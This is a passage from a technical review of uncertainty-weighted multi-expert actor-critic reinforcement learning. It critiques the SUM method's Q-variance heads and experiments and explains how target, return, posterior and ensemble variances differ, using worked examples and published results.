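With state-only weights, the totals are 10*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ for *a*₁ and 30*c*₁ + 5*c*₂ for *a*₂. The total for *a*₂ is larger by 20*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, which is positive when both weights are positive. Training therefore cannot make the module choose *a*₁.

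Now give each state-action pair its own variance: 1 where a critic is right and 100 where it is wrong. Weight each Q-value by the inverse of its variance and divide by the sum of the weights:

*a*₁: (10/1 + 2/100) / (1/1 + 1/100) ≈ 9.9

*a*₂: (30/100 + 5/1) / (1/100 + 1/1) ≈ 5.2

This chooses *a*₁, and both estimates are close to the truth. The result doesn't depend on the round number 100. The squared errors of the two wrong Q-values are 64 and 625, and using those instead gives 9.9 and 5.0.

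Inverse-variance weighting is only an illustration here; SUM instead uses the variances to train a gating network. If several estimates are independent and unbiased, inverse-variance weighting gives the weighted average with the lowest variance. *WIMLE* (2026) similarly proves that, when training a critic whose output is linear in its features, weighting each transition by the inverse of its target's variance gives the most precise parameters of any linear unbiased method.

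A variance for each pair makes the right choice possible but doesn't guarantee it, because real critics don't meet those conditions very well. A critic that outputs 30 when the truth is 5 may be biased, and heads that share layers can make the same mistakes. The variances also have to be roughly right. If the 1s and 100s in the example are swapped, the estimates become 2.1 and 29.8, and *a*₂ is chosen by a wide margin.

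State-only weights can work when one critic is better for every action. If Critic 2 had output the true values of 10 and 5, *a*₁ would score higher whenever *c*₂ was more than four times *c*₁, and the module could learn weights such as *c*₂ = 0.9 and *c*₁ = 0.1. SOUP was meant to solve a similar problem, in which some heads have trained less well than others.

### Why several tasks make it harder

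Critics are more likely to have mixed strengths when an agent learns several tasks. Zheng, Yuan and Lin had already suggested in *Learning to Run challenge solutions* that each head could concentrate on its own sub-task. Suppose one critic has trained mostly on flat ground and another mostly on walls. As the robot approaches a wall, the flat-ground critic may be accurate about a short step and wrong about a high jump, while the reverse may be true of the wall critic. The better critic then depends on which action is being evaluated, even though the state is the same.

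Differences in reward between tasks cause a separate problem. *Distral* (2017), a multi-task method that the SUM paper cites, warns that different reward schemes can easily lead one task to dominate the training of a shared model. In SOUP, if one task's rewards are 100 times as large as another's, a critic trained mostly on the first task will output Q-values about 100 times as large as those of a critic trained mostly on the second. Its weight would have to be about a hundredth of the other critic's for the two to have similar influence on the total.

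The reward also multiplies the module's update. One step in the task with larger rewards can change the module as much as 100 similar steps in the other task, however accurate the critics are in either. How often a task gives rewards also matters. If a task gives a reward only on the last of 1,000 steps, the update is zero on the other 999.

A Q-variance head gets more specific feedback, because each squared error belongs to one critic, one state and one action, and is informative even when the reward is zero. The head also receives the critic's own features, so it doesn't have to work out from the state alone where that critic is weak. Differences in reward scale can still affect it. SUM learned faster than SOUP on groups of tasks, but the two methods differ in more than the source of the confidence score.

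### Other ways to assess each action

An algorithm can get a separate uncertainty for each action without a variance head, by measuring how much several critics disagree. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes SUNRISE, which also has several actors and critics. SUNRISE picks the proposed action with the best combination of high expected return and high disagreement among the critics. In the example, the average scores are 6 for *a*₁ and 17.5 for *a*₂, with standard deviations of 4 and 12.5, so SUNRISE would choose *a*₂ as well.

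That choice makes sense for exploration, since trying *a*₂ produces data that can correct the score of 30. An agent that needs to avoid failure could subtract the disagreement instead, and would choose *a*₁ if it subtracted more than about 1.35 standard deviations.

Another option is to drop the weights and use a quantile of the critics' values, as *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) does when it computes TD targets. A low quantile limits the effect of one inflated score. It wouldn't help in the example, where the lower scores are 2 for *a*₁ and 5 for *a*₂, because the critic that underrates *a*₁ would determine its value.

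Researchers ran into the same state-only limitation in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test unfamiliar actions. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) used a novelty score that measures how poorly a network trained on the dataset reproduces the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. A large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar input. They describe the usual practice of computing this score from states only as "very common, but arbitrary". A state-only score is the same for every action in a state, so it can't steer the agent away from the unfamiliar ones.

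Nikulin and colleagues therefore gave both networks the action as well as the state. On data from a walking robot, the score distinguished the dataset's actions from random and altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. However, it measures uncertainty only about the current state and action, and a familiar action can still lead to states where the critic has little data.

Adding the action as an input was also not enough by itself. The actor couldn't learn to find actions with low novelty when the fixed network received the state and action joined into one list, but it could when the state rescaled and shifted the network's internal features. The learning network's design also affected the average score across six datasets, which was 89.6 with simple joining, 67.3 with a gating design and 99.9 with a layer that multiplied state and action features together.

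## How did SUM use Q-variances, and what did its experiments show?

SUM uses its Q-variances during training to decide which expert acts and which experts learn from the outcome. A gating network learns to imitate these decisions so that it can choose an expert by itself after training.

### One training step

With K experts, a single step works like this:

1. Each actor head receives the state and proposes an action. Its paired critic head outputs a Q-value and a Q-variance for that action.
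2. A fixed rule converts these Q-values and Q-variances into a target vector with one number per expert.
3. The expert with the largest number acts, with some random noise added for exploration.
4. The replay buffer stores the transition along with the target vector, which also serves as a mask. Each number is the probability that the expert in question will train on this transition.
5. SUM picks one expert at random and updates its actor and critic on a batch of transitions.
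6. The gating network receives the states in the batch and outputs a vector for each. Training reduces the squared difference between these vectors and the stored ones.

The gating network therefore needs no human labels, which is why Zheng and colleagues call it self-supervised. But its targets are set when each transition enters the buffer, so it can learn from variances that the critics no longer predict.

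In SUM, unlike in SOUP, each critic scores only its partner's proposal, so the method never compares two critics' scores for the same action. Zheng and colleagues compare the Q-variance heads to an ensemble, but SUM's rule doesn't use ensemble variance.

### How the target vector is built

SUM first checks whether one expert is clearly the best, meaning that its Q-value is about twice as high as any other and its variance is the lowest. If so, only that expert gets a mark. Otherwise, the *x* experts with the highest variances get one, where *x* is normally 2. A softmax then turns the marks into shares that add up to 1:

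share of expert *k* = exp(*H*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*H*ⱼ)

*H*ₖ is the expert's mark, or 0 if it has none. Here is an invented example with three experts in two states:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Q = 80, σ² = 9 | Q = 30, σ² = 60 | Q = 25, σ² = 40 | Expert 1 |
| State B | Q = 50, σ² = 4 | Q = 45, σ² = 100 | Q = 40, σ² = 400 | Experts 2 and 3 |

In state B, Expert 1 has the highest Q-value and by far the lowest variance, but it gets no mark because 50 isn't twice 45. The shares are 16%, 42% and 42% if a mark is worth 1, and close to 0%, 50% and 50% if it is worth a very large number. Experts 2 and 3 tie in both cases, and the formula for choosing the action doesn't specify which of them acts.

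The factor of two also makes the rule sensitive to constant rewards. Suppose a task adds a reward of 1 per step for staying upright. With a γ of 0.99, this adds about 100 to every Q-value in a long episode. Q-values of 80 and 30 become 180 and 130, so the first is no longer more than twice the second, even though the experts are as good as before.

### Trusting low variance, exploring high variance

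Zheng and colleagues argue that on unknown tasks, experts with lower uncertainty deserve more confidence. During training, however, they favour the most uncertain experts when none is clearly the best, reasoning that these may still discover higher rewards, while the others may be stuck with a mediocre behaviour that no small change improves.

These two ideas are compatible if the agent explores during training and relies on the low-variance experts afterwards, but SUM doesn't make this switch. Its gating network learns from the target vectors, including the exploratory ones, and then chooses the expert by itself during testing. In state B, it would have learned to prefer Experts 2 and 3, and would still prefer them when exploration no longer had any benefit.

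It's hard to tell how often this matters. According to Zheng and colleagues, the rule marks a single expert in about 85% of cases. With *x* = 2, only a clearly best expert can be marked alone, so SUM would usually follow the low-variance expert. However, one version of SUM gradually reduces *x*. Once *x* reaches 1, the exploratory rule also marks a single expert, the most uncertain one, and the 85% could include many of those cases. One expert's Q-value probably wouldn't be twice as high as the others' so often unless the experts differed greatly in skill.

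SUM also cannot use Q-variance to respond to unseen tasks during testing, because the gating network receives only the state and the critics play no part in choosing actions. If a robot met an unfamiliar wall and every Q-variance rose, the gating network would still choose an expert by extrapolating from its training states.

This differs from the flaw in SOUP's state-only weights because choosing a deterministic expert also determines the action. A network that sees only the state can therefore, in principle, always choose the right expert, but it must have learned that choice beforehand.

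### Decayed masks

Gating networks often choose the same few experts. Those experts then get most of the experience, improve faster and become even more likely to be chosen. Zheng and colleagues saw this happen in SUM and added decayed-mask experience replay (DMER) to counter it.

DMER starts with *x* equal to the number of experts and lowers it during training. With five experts, all five get a mark at first unless one is clearly the best, so they have equal chances of training on each transition and learn the same basic skills. Later, fewer experts get a mark, and each trains on a different part of the data. A high-variance expert is a sensible choice to train, even if it would be a poor choice to act, because its predictions have the most room to improve.

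The published decay rate is 0.9997. If each reduction multiplies *x* by this number, *x* falls from 5 to 1 in about 5,400 reductions. The published algorithm reduces *x* at every time step, so shared learning would end after five or six full-length episodes of 1,000 steps, while training lasted up to 10,000 episodes. Reducing *x* once per episode would make shared learning last about half of training, which fits the description of an early and a late period much better.

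### Single tasks with new random seeds

Zheng and colleagues first trained agents on Hopper and Walker2D separately, using DDPG with one or three heads and SUM with one, three or five. They then tested the agents on the same task with different random seeds. The DDPG agents lost 32% to 51% of their training return, and the SUM agents lost 5% to 28%.

The ranges don't overlap, which suggests that even SUM with one head lost less than DDPG with three. With one head there is no choice of expert, so the variance cannot affect which action the robot takes, and the benefit must come from training with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. This is evidence that the loss helps train Q-values, but not that the variance can be used to warn of error. A new seed also changes only the random details of a run, not the robot or the reward scheme.

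### Eight bodies in sequence

The next experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. *Benchmark Environments for Multitask Learning in Continuous Domains* (Henderson, Chang and colleagues, 2017) introduced variants of it with altered feet, legs, thighs or torso. In the "big" variants, the part's mass and width are multiplied by 1.25, and in the "small" variants by 0.75.

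Zheng and colleagues tested SUM for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained SUM with three experts on the eight bodies one after another, measuring the return on each body immediately after training on it and again after training on all eight. For comparison, they reprinted Henderson and colleagues' results for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

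| Body | TRPO, just after | TRPO, at the end | Change | SUM, just after | SUM, at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small foot | 899 | 2,003 | 55% | 1,441 | 3,460 | 58% |
| Big foot | 1,998 | 2,212 | 10% | 1,532 | 2,392 | 36% |
| Small leg | 1,494 | 2,327 | 36% | 2,243 | 4,233 | 47% |
| Big leg | 2,102 | 2,270 | 7% | 2,234 | 3,147 | 29% |
| Small thigh | 1,672 | 2,555 | 35% | 2,041 | 3,346 | 39% |
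| Big thigh | 2,346 | 2,425 | 3% | 1,805 | 2,465 | 27% |
| Small torso | 1,845 | 2,295 | 20% | 1,816 | 2,870 | 37% |
| Big torso | 2,620 | 2,686 | 2% | 2,809 | 3,478 | 19% |

The percentages are gains, expressed as a share of the final return. For TRPO with small feet, the gain is (2,003 − 899) / 2,003 = 55%. The original TRPO table confirms that 2,003 is the final return, because it gives the same number for the fully trained policy. A reader might expect the percentages to be losses, since the experiment is about forgetting, but that reading would make SUM look worse than TRPO in every row.

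Training on later bodies improved both algorithms' performance on earlier ones instead of causing forgetting, and SUM improved more. Immediately after training on each body, SUM's return was on average only 6% higher than TRPO's, and it was lower on three of the eight bodies. By the end of training, SUM's return was higher on all eight and 35% higher on average.

A benchmark that causes no forgetting can't be used to test whether SUM prevents it. The same collection includes harder tests. When Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on the hopping robot under increasing gravity, its return at three-quarters of normal gravity fell from 2,245 to 414 by the end of training. Zheng and colleagues don't report results for SUM on that sequence.

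Later tasks cannot explain all of SUM's gains. Big torso was the last body, so both of its measurements should come from the same agent. Yet SUM's two figures for it differ by 669 points, compared with 66 for TRPO. Each figure is an average over 20 test episodes, and given the reported spreads, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 300. SUM's agent may have had extra training between the two measurements, which could also explain some of the gains on the other bodies.

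SUM also differs from TRPO in much more than its use of Q-variances. TRPO trains one policy on fresh data, while SUM has three experts and a replay buffer. Unless the buffer was emptied between tasks, SUM could keep training on data from earlier bodies. TRPO also learned all the small parts before the big ones, whereas SUM alternated between them. A comparison with DDPG using three heads and the same buffer would have been more informative.

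Zheng and colleagues also trained SUM on all eight bodies at the same time. The average return was 3,323, compared with 3,174 for training in sequence, and five of the eight bodies did better. Only the robot's body varied, so this experiment doesn't support their conclusion that SUM can learn simultaneously from tasks with varying reward schemes.

### Bodies absent from training

To test SUM on unseen tasks, Zheng and colleagues trained it for 3 million steps on some bodies and tested it on others. In one set of tests, they trained it on variants of the feet and thighs and tested it on variants of the legs and torso. In another, they trained it on bodies with small parts and tested it on bodies with big parts.

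| Training bodies | Average training return | Test bodies | Average test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet and thighs | 5,196 | Legs and torsos | 5,221 |
| Small parts | 5,415 | Big parts | 5,396 |

SUM did about as well on the unseen bodies as on those it had trained on. Its lowest test return was 4,326, on the body with big feet. That probably reflects a harder body more than poor transfer, because SUM scored only 4,487 when that body was included in training.

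These tests have no DDPG or SOUP results, and other evidence suggests that an ordinary agent would also have transferred well. Henderson and colleagues recorded TRPO's return at the first iteration of training on each new body. After TRPO had learned the four small variants, its initial return on each big variant was 82% to 94% of its return at the end of training on that variant.

*Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) rejects the body variants as a multi-task benchmark because an agent trained only on the standard HalfCheetah performed well enough on them to show that the tasks were too closely related. The paper replaces them with five obstacle courses, where an agent that masters one shouldn't succeed on the others without further training. The variants remain in use, though. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning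 with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) includes all eight as a benchmark called HalfCheetah-MT8.

### An unfamiliar wall

The wall task is a harder test of transfer. The robot has to get over a wall placed at a random distance, between 1.8 and 3.8 metres, ahead of its starting point. Zheng and colleagues say the reward is also different. SUM earned 3,955 ± 451 on this task after training only on the eight bodies, and 4,017 ± 501 after training on the wall task itself.

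Chance could easily produce a gap of 62 points in 20 test episodes. On these figures, practice with the body variants was as useful as practice with the wall. But the ± values describe the spread between episodes, not between separately trained agents, and training SUM again might change either average by more than 62 points.

Zheng and colleagues say that common multi-task agents always get stuck in front of this wall, but they give no returns for such agents. The TRPO results suggest otherwise. After training on flat ground, TRPO's return at the first iteration on the wall task was 2,044, and training there raised it only to 2,159. If the task mainly rewards running forward, a robot that stopped less than 4 metres from its start would earn very little, so TRPO must often have got past the wall before training on that task.

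Zheng and colleagues don't explain how an agent trained on the body variants could receive the extra inputs used in the wall tasks. According to the benchmark's website, *Continuous Mujoco Modified OpenAI Gym Environments*, the wall tasks add ten distance readings to the usual observations. The benchmark provides flat courses with the same ten inputs, all set to zero, so that an agent can train with the right input size before it encounters a wall, but the body variants are separate tasks.

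If the missing inputs were zeros during training, SUM could not have learned what the distance readings meant. Its success would then suggest that running vigorously gets the robot over the wall, whether or not it detects the wall in advance. The critics' response to the sensors would depend on weights that training had barely adjusted, so their Q-variances near the wall could be high or low by chance.

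### Mixtures of Hopper and Humanoid tasks

The final experiments compared SUM with SOUP when learning several tasks at once. The Hopper group included tasks with flat ground, walls and stairs, and used three experts. The Humanoid group included standing up, running, passing a wall, and a task that required all three, and used five experts. Each episode used a task chosen at random from the group.

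SUM with decayed masks learned faster than SOUP and reached higher returns in both groups. It also did better than SUM without the masks. Zheng and colleagues counted how often each expert acted during 1,000 test steps. A single head dominated in SOUP. No single expert dominated in SUM without decayed masks, but it still used its experts unevenly. Adding the masks made their use more balanced, and different experts then tended to specialise in one or two tasks.

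The imbalance was particularly severe in the Humanoid group because the standing-up task gives denser rewards and much larger returns than the others. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, TRPO earned about 75,900 for standing up and 270 for running. Zheng and colleagues rescaled the rewards, but the expert trained on standing up still dominated until they added the decayed masks.

The Q-variances alone did not distribute the work properly among the experts. The remedy in effect relied on them less at first, since every expert gets a mark regardless of its variance when *x* equals the number of experts. Differences in reward scale may have contributed to the problem, because they can distort the variances as well as the Q-values.

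These experiments provide more evidence about SUM as a whole than about any one part. SUM and SOUP differ in their loss, how critics score actions, how the agent chooses an expert and how experts share data. Only the comparison between the two versions of SUM isolates a single change, the masks. SOUP is also a single-task method and not a very demanding baseline. Zheng and colleagues do not compare SUM with a multi-task method such as Distral in these experiments.

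### Did the variances themselves help?

A simple way to test whether the variances help SUM choose would be to shuffle them among the experts before building each target vector, leaving everything else unchanged. If returns stayed the same, the variances would not be helping. Zheng and colleagues report no such experiment.

The SUM paper also calls the variances "well-calibrated" without comparing them with the critics' errors. That comparison would be easy on the training tasks, where the variances and TD targets are available. For an unseen task, the researchers could have run the trained critics alongside the robot and checked whether the variances rose where the Q-values were wrong. The wall would have been a good place to do this, but the paper reports only returns.

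SUM's high returns on unseen tasks can't show whether its Q-variances measure value uncertainty on those tasks. SUM did nearly as well on the new bodies and the wall as it did with direct training, so there was no clear failure for a high variance to predict. Low variances on these tasks could mean that the variances are accurate, or that they are low on every task. A useful test would include tasks on which SUM fails and tasks on which it succeeds, and check whether the variances are higher on the tasks where it fails.

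### Later uses

No independent replication of SUM appears to have been published. The clearest reuse is by the same group, in a 2019 Chinese patent application from Tsinghua University's Shenzhen Graduate School. The application, *Hybrid expert reinforcement learning method and system*, describes the same combination of experts, uncertainty estimates and a self-supervised gating network.

Similar architectures have appeared since, but they select or combine experts in other ways. *CMoE* (2026) trains humanoid robots to cross varied terrain and, like SUM, pairs each actor with a critic that evaluates only that actor. Its critics output values without variances, and its gating network blends the experts' actions instead of choosing one. If two experts output torques of 10 and 20 and the gating network weights them 0.7 and 0.3, the robot applies a torque of 13.

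*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses confidence to weight the experts that guide its search for a controller that meets given requirements. It measures confidence by how decisively each expert prefers one action in the initial state, and combines this with the expert's record on similar problems that it has already solved. The weights then stay fixed for the whole search. SUM's rule has no such record, so an expert whose variance is wrong on a certain kind of task can keep misleading it.

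## What kind of uncertainty does the head measure?

SUM's Q-variance head measures how far TD targets usually fall from the Q-value. On an unseen task, an agent would need something else: a measure of how much it doesn't yet know about the Q-value. Researchers call both of these the variance of Q, and they use the phrase for two other quantities as well:

- **Target variance** is the spread of the one-step TD target, *r* + γQ′(*s′*,*a′*), for a given state and action. SUM's heads estimate this, plus any error in the fit.
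- **Return variance** is the spread of the whole discounted return from one run to another. DSAC's critic estimates this.
- **Posterior variance** is the uncertainty that remains about the *average* return after the agent has seen a limited amount of data. It expresses what Zanger and colleagues call value uncertainty as a variance.
- **Ensemble variance** is the disagreement between several critics. SUNRISE uses it, and researchers often treat it as an approximation of the posterior variance.

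Posterior variance is epistemic, and ensemble variance is meant to be, while target variance and return variance are mainly aleatoric.

### A chain with one coin toss

Suppose an agent starts in state *s*₀ and moves to *s*₁ without receiving a reward. At *s*₁ it receives +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the run ends. The agent has no choices, so the Q-value depends only on the state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The true Q-value is 0 in both states.

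At *s*₁ the TD target is just the reward, because the episode ends there. Every target is 10 away from the Q-value of 0, so the head learns a variance of 100. At *s*₀ the target is always 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the head learns a variance of 0. But the return from *s*₀ is either +9 or −9, so its variance is 81. The head's estimate leaves out this variance because the target contains only the average value of *s*₁. DSAC would come much closer to 81, since it samples the next value from a distribution.

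*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) uses the same two-output critic and loss as SUM and describes the variance as a measure of "temporal (one-step) aleatoric uncertainty". Its algorithm, STAC, subtracts β standard deviations from the next state's value when it computes a target. With β = 0.5 and ignoring STAC's bonus for varied actions, the target at *s*₀ would be 0.9 × (0 − 0.5 × 10) = −4.5. The Q-value at *s*₀ would then reflect the risk at *s*₁, but the variance at *s*₀ would still be 0.

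STAC is meant to limit overestimation, and Özalp argues that target variance is the right quantity for this because the actor exploits random variation in the targets. STAC had higher returns on eight of nine tasks than a version that instead took the lower of two critics' values. However, Özalp chose β and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) separately for each task, and the other version had no dropout. Of the five values of β tested, 0 was best on three of the nine tasks, so subtracting the standard deviation didn't help on those three.

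### Recovering the return variance

A critic can learn the correct value of 81 if its variance output has a different target. Let *G* be the return from state *s*, *G*₁ the return from the next state *s′*, and δ the TD error, *r* + γQ(*s′*) − Q(*s*). Since *G* = *r* + γ*G*₁,

*G* − Q(*s*) = δ + γ(*G*₁ − Q(*s′*))

The return variance is the average square of the left-hand side. Squaring the right-hand side gives δ², γ²(*G*₁ − Q(*s′*))² and a cross term, 2γδ(*G*₁ − Q(*s′*)). If the Q-values are correct, the cross term averages to zero, because returns from any next state *s′* are equal to Q(*s′*) on average. This leaves

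Var(*s*) = average of [δ² + γ² Var(*s′*)]

The variance follows a Bellman equation with the squared TD error as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. At *s*₁ the variance is 100. At *s*₀ the TD error is 0, so the variance is 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 81.

In *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance*, Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues turned this equation into a learning algorithm. One learner estimates the values, and a second estimates the variance by using the squared TD errors as its rewards. They compared this direct method with an indirect one, which learns the average squared return and subtracts the square of the average return. The subtraction can turn a small relative error into a large one. If returns average 1,000 with a variance of 100, the average squared return is 1,000,100, and an error of 0.1% in it changes the variance by about 1,000.

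On a short chain with random rewards, the two methods did about equally well when all the learners had the same learning rate. When the value learner's rate was ten times as high, the indirect estimate first fell well below zero, which is impossible for a variance, while the direct estimate approached the correct value smoothly. The direct method was also much more accurate on a 30-state random walk where the learners had to generalise between states.

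Sherstan and colleagues also found that when the Q-values were wrong, the direct estimates tended to be too high, because the squared TD errors include the mistakes in the Q-values. The indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average but fluctuated much more, and the direct method had the smaller squared error overall. None of these experiments used neural networks.

### How each variance changes with more data

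Return variance is useful for avoiding risk, but it doesn't measure how precisely the agent has estimated the Q-value. Suppose the agent has run through the chain 25 times, receiving +10 on 15 runs and −10 on the other 10. The average is 2, so the critic learns a Q-value of 2 at *s*₁. The mean squared error there is 96, which the head learns as the variance.

At *s*₀ every target is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The critic learns a Q-value of 1.8 and a variance of 0, even though the true Q-value is 0. If the agent knows that each toss has a variance of 100 and has no other information about the average, the posterior variance at *s*₁ is 100/25 = 4. At *s*₀ it is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, a standard deviation of 1.8, which happens to equal the error.

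With different amounts of data, the two variances at *s*₁ move in opposite directions:

| Tosses seen | Head's variance, on average | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 96 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 0.01 |

These figures assume that the critic fits the observed tosses as well as possible. After a single toss of +10, it can output a Q-value of 10 with no error, and the loss pushes the variance towards 0. The head therefore predicts the lowest variance when the agent has the least data. The effect would usually be weaker in a large network, which also generalises from similar states, but nothing in the loss raises the variance for rare inputs.

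A more sophisticated statistical method can't solve the problem at *s*₀ if it uses only the targets there, because all 25 are 1.8 and so suggest little uncertainty. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) makes the general point that Bayesian methods trained on TD targets infer uncertainty about the Bellman update rather than the Q-value.

Ensembles can have the same problem. If several critics share one target network, they all learn 1.8 at *s*₀. If each critic has its own target network and learns from a different sample of the tosses, their estimates will differ at *s*₁, and this difference will carry over to *s*₀.

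### An action the agent has never tried

If *s*₁ also has a second action that the agent has never taken, no transition in the replay buffer contains that action in *s*₁. SUM's loss is an average over the transitions in the buffer, so the head could output a variance of 0.1 or 1,000 for this action without changing the loss.

The network still outputs a variance for an untried action, but this is an extrapolation that depends on the network's starting weights and on how training changed them to fit other inputs. If the untried action resembles a familiar one with predictable rewards, the head will probably output a low variance for both, even if the untried action makes the robot fall. A high variance for the untried action would be equally uninformative, because it might just reflect noisy rewards for some other action.

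During training, an agent can correct the head's variance estimate for an untried action by trying the action and storing the result. An agent that has stopped learning can't make this correction on an unseen task. The Q-value for the untried action is also an extrapolation, so the Q-value and the variance estimate can both be wrong at the same time.

The critics in an ensemble may disagree about an untried action, which gives some protection, but they don't always. Mai, Mani and Paull (2022) point out in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation* that newly initialised networks all output small values, so their disagreement is too low at the start of training. One remedy is to add the output of a different fixed, random network to each critic. Each critic learns to cancel this added output where there are data, but elsewhere the added outputs still differ,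 so the critics continue to disagree.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

A learned output can estimate the posterior variance if its training target includes a measure of missing data. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, use a recursion much like the one for return variance, but replace the squared TD error with the local uncertainty ν(*s*,*a*). This is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the average reward and the transition probabilities for one state and action. With discounting, the equation is

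*u*(*s*,*a*) = ν(*s*,*a*) + γ² × average of *u*(*s′*,*a′*)

After 25 tosses in the chain, ν is 4 at *s*₁. If the agent knows that *s*₀ always leads to *s*₁ with no reward, ν is 0 at *s*₀ and *u* there is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that *u* is never smaller than the posterior variance, as long as the agent can't visit a state twice in one episode and the average rewards lie within known limits.

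Many earlier methods gave the agent an exploration bonus at each step in proportion to the standard deviation, but standard deviations don't add up correctly over several steps. Suppose one action leads to a single reward with a variance of 1, and another leads to ten independent rewards with a variance of 0.1 each. After the agent has tried each action *n* times, the posterior variance is 1/*n* for both. Adding the ten standard deviations makes the bonus for the second action about 3.2 (√10) times too large. The agent would have to try the second action ten times as often as the first for the two bonuses to be equal.

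For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues added an uncertainty head to DQN, a standard algorithm that outputs a Q-value for each possible action. They estimated the local uncertainty from how unusual the network's last-layer features were for a given action, so the estimate shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of visits. The head's target was this local uncertainty plus γ² times the head's own output at the next step. The head's gradients didn't reach the shared layers, so they couldn't affect the Q-values. To choose an action, the agent added random noise to each Q-value in proportion to √*u*, where *u* is the head's output for that action. This made it try uncertain actions more often.

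The method improved DQN's score on 51 of 57 games. The results below are percentages of a human expert's score.

| Agent | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 21 |
| DQN with a local bonus | 77% | 24 |
| Uncertainty head, 1-step updates | 95% | 26 |
| Uncertainty head, 150-step updates | 126% | 35 |

The local bonus used the same estimate of local uncertainty but added it to the reward as a standard deviation. The uncertainty head did better, which suggests that how an agent passes uncertainty back matters. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that Atari games violate several of the theorem's assumptions, so its guarantee for *u* does not apply there. The scores show better exploration, but they don't measure whether *u* matches the errors in the Q-values.

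This head also has to extrapolate for untried actions, because it trains only on actions that the agent took. The local uncertainty is more reliable for untried actions, because the algorithm calculates it from a record of past features and it stays high for features that the agent has rarely seen with that action.

### A tighter equation and QU-SAC

The uncertainty Bellman equation can overestimate the posterior variance because errors in the values of different next states may partly cancel. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the values of the two states are independent, with the same mean and a posterior variance of 4 each. Ignoring discounting, the Q-value is the average of the two values, so its posterior variance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. The equation instead averages the two variances and gives 4.

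*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives a local term that corrects this. In the example, the term equals −2, reducing the total from 4 to the correct 2. The paper proves that the corrected equation gives the exact posterior variance if states can't repeat and what the agent learns about one state-action pair gives it no information about the others. In the paper's own small example, an earlier version of the equation gave 21.3 where the true variance was 15.7, an overestimate of about 36%.

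DeepSea is a grid where the agent gets a large reward only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. In tests on DeepSea, agents using the corrected equation found the reward sooner than agents using the other methods, and their advantage grew with the size of the grid.

Their algorithm for robots and other continuous tasks is Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC). It estimates uncertainty in four steps:

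1. Several networks learn to predict the next state and reward from the agent's data.
2. Each of these models generates simulated experience, and a separate critic learns from each model's simulations.
3. The variance across the critics' Q-values serves as the local uncertainty.
4. A further network, the U-net, learns to predict this local uncertainty plus its own output at the next simulated step, with the sum multiplied by γ².

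The actor then maximises the average Q-value plus λ√*U*, where *U* is the U-net's output. A positive λ encourages exploration and a negative λ encourages caution. The simulations can include actions the agent has never taken, so the U-net can train on those too, but this helps only if the models or critics make different predictions about them.

QU-SAC uses the ensemble variance in place of the exact local term, because Luis and colleagues found that a closely related term was often around 0.001, too small for the U-net to learn from easily. But the ensemble variance of a Q-value already includes uncertainty about later steps, and the U-net adds that uncertainty again. If the ensemble variance is 4 at every step and γ is 0.99, the U-net's correct output is about 197. Its output may still rank actions usefully, but √*U* does not give the likely size of an error.

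On six exploration tasks with rare rewards, QU-SAC with the U-net performed best on four and best overall. On a pendulum task, the version that used the ensemble variance without a U-net found the reward in only some runs, while the U-net version explored more reliably. With a negative λ as its only source of caution, QU-SAC also learned from fixed datasets. It averaged 70.4 on 12 robot datasets, compared with 66.8 for the paper's implementation of MOPO, which penalises actions whose results its models predict will be noisy. CBOP, the strongest method in the comparison, scored 79.3.

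*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also identifies practical problems with representing epistemic uncertainty in deep critics and passing it from step to step, so the difficulty of using this theory with neural networks isn't specific to QU-SAC.

### Variance heads inside an ensemble

Another approach is to train several critics, each with a variance head. Suppose two critics evaluate the same action and output Q-values of 10 and 20, each with a variance of 1. The mean Q-value is 15, and each critic is 5 away from it, so the variance between the Q-values is 5² = 25. If both critics are equally plausible, the total variance is the average of the two output variances plus the variance between the Q-values, or 1 + 25 = 26.

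SUM's gate would receive only the two variances of 1, and both critics would look reliable. To calculate the disagreement, Zheng and colleagues would have needed every critic to score the same action, as in SOUP.

Mai and colleagues use both parts in inverse-variance reinforcement learning (IV-RL). A TD target can be unreliable because the critic is unsure about the next state's value, or because the reward, the next state or the next action is random. IV-RL has a separate loss for each case and adds them together:

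- One loss divides each squared TD error by the estimated variance of the next Q-value, which is the average variance plus the disagreement of five critics. A small constant keeps a few transitions from dominating the batch. The weights are also normalised within the batch, so it matters less if all the variances are too high or too low.
- The other loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood that SUM uses, which Mai and colleagues usually multiplied by 5 or 10.

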